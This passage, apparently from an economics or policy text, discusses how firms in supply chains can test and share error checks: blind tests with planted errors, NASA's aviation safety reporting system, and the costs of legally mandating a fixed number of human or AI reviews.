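Blind tests measure the check more directly. American clinical laboratories, for example, have to analyze samples from outside testing programs without knowing the correct result. They can't send the samples to another laboratory or compare answers before the deadline. But the staff usually know they are handling a test sample, so they may take extra care.

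Trading partners could do something similar by hiding known errors in each other's routine work. Making this a regular part of contracts is a proposal rather than an established practice. With 100 planted errors, a fall in detection from 80% to 60% would be unlikely to happen by chance. The firms would need to agree whether a poor result leads to help or a penalty. A supplier that expects a penalty may try to work out which errors were planted.

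Partners can also refuse to deal with a firm that doesn't check. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association, IATA, could forbid its members from accepting bags transferred from airlines that don't meet its security rules. Without such a ban, an association can control only its own members, and a dangerous bag may come from an airline that never joined.

### Sharing reports of errors

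In December 1974, a TWA plane approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report dangerous situations and errors, including their own. NASA removes identifying details, then warns the industry about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports within ten days and meets other conditions. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It also helps that the reports go to NASA, because people may be reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses.

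The reports can reveal links between events that look minor to each firm. They can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to report and can't report what nobody noticed. More reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report errors.

A similar system could help firms in other supply chains, for example by showing them that a forger has been trying one firm after another. The firms would have to protect customers' information and avoid revealing to the forger which invoices aroused suspicion. They would also need some assurance that a partner wouldn't immediately sue them if they admitted an error.

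### The case against freezing checks

A law that kept all five checks in the example would waste money, because the fifth costs more than it saves the whole group. Preventing one error with the fifth check costs about $390,000, nearly four times the $100,000 of harm the error would do, even before counting delays and false alarms. If an escaped error did $1 million of harm, though, the fifth check would be worth keeping.

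The right number of checks also depends on facts a legislature may not have. In the version of the example with easy and hard errors, the fifth check saves the group about $16 per item even at the original level of harm. A rule based on the independent version would let firms drop a check worth three times its cost.

A required check can also become a formality. If inspectors ask for a signature, a busy reviewer can sign without looking carefully. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing whether reviewers catch known errors, but that takes more work than inspecting a form.

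Requiring a human reviewer could also block a better or cheaper method. In the example, four human checks cost $21.60 per item, including losses from the errors they miss. One human check and five independent AI checks that each catch 60% of errors cost about $7.30. But if the five AI checks are copies of one model that always misses the same errors, 800 errors per million escape and the cost rises to about $85. Whether a law requiring four human checks would save money therefore depends on whether the AI checks are independent.

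One alternative is to let a firm remove a reviewer after a trial in which the old and new checks examine the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. Companies already run old and new systems side by side for other purposes, but doing so for this purpose in chains of firms is a proposal. If each error causes $100,000 of harm, a reviewer who costs $5 per item is worth keeping when they catch more than 50 errors per million items that no other check would stop. That is only five errors in a trial of 100,000 items, so a short trial could easily miss them. The firm would also have to ask its partners which of those errors their own reviewers would have caught.
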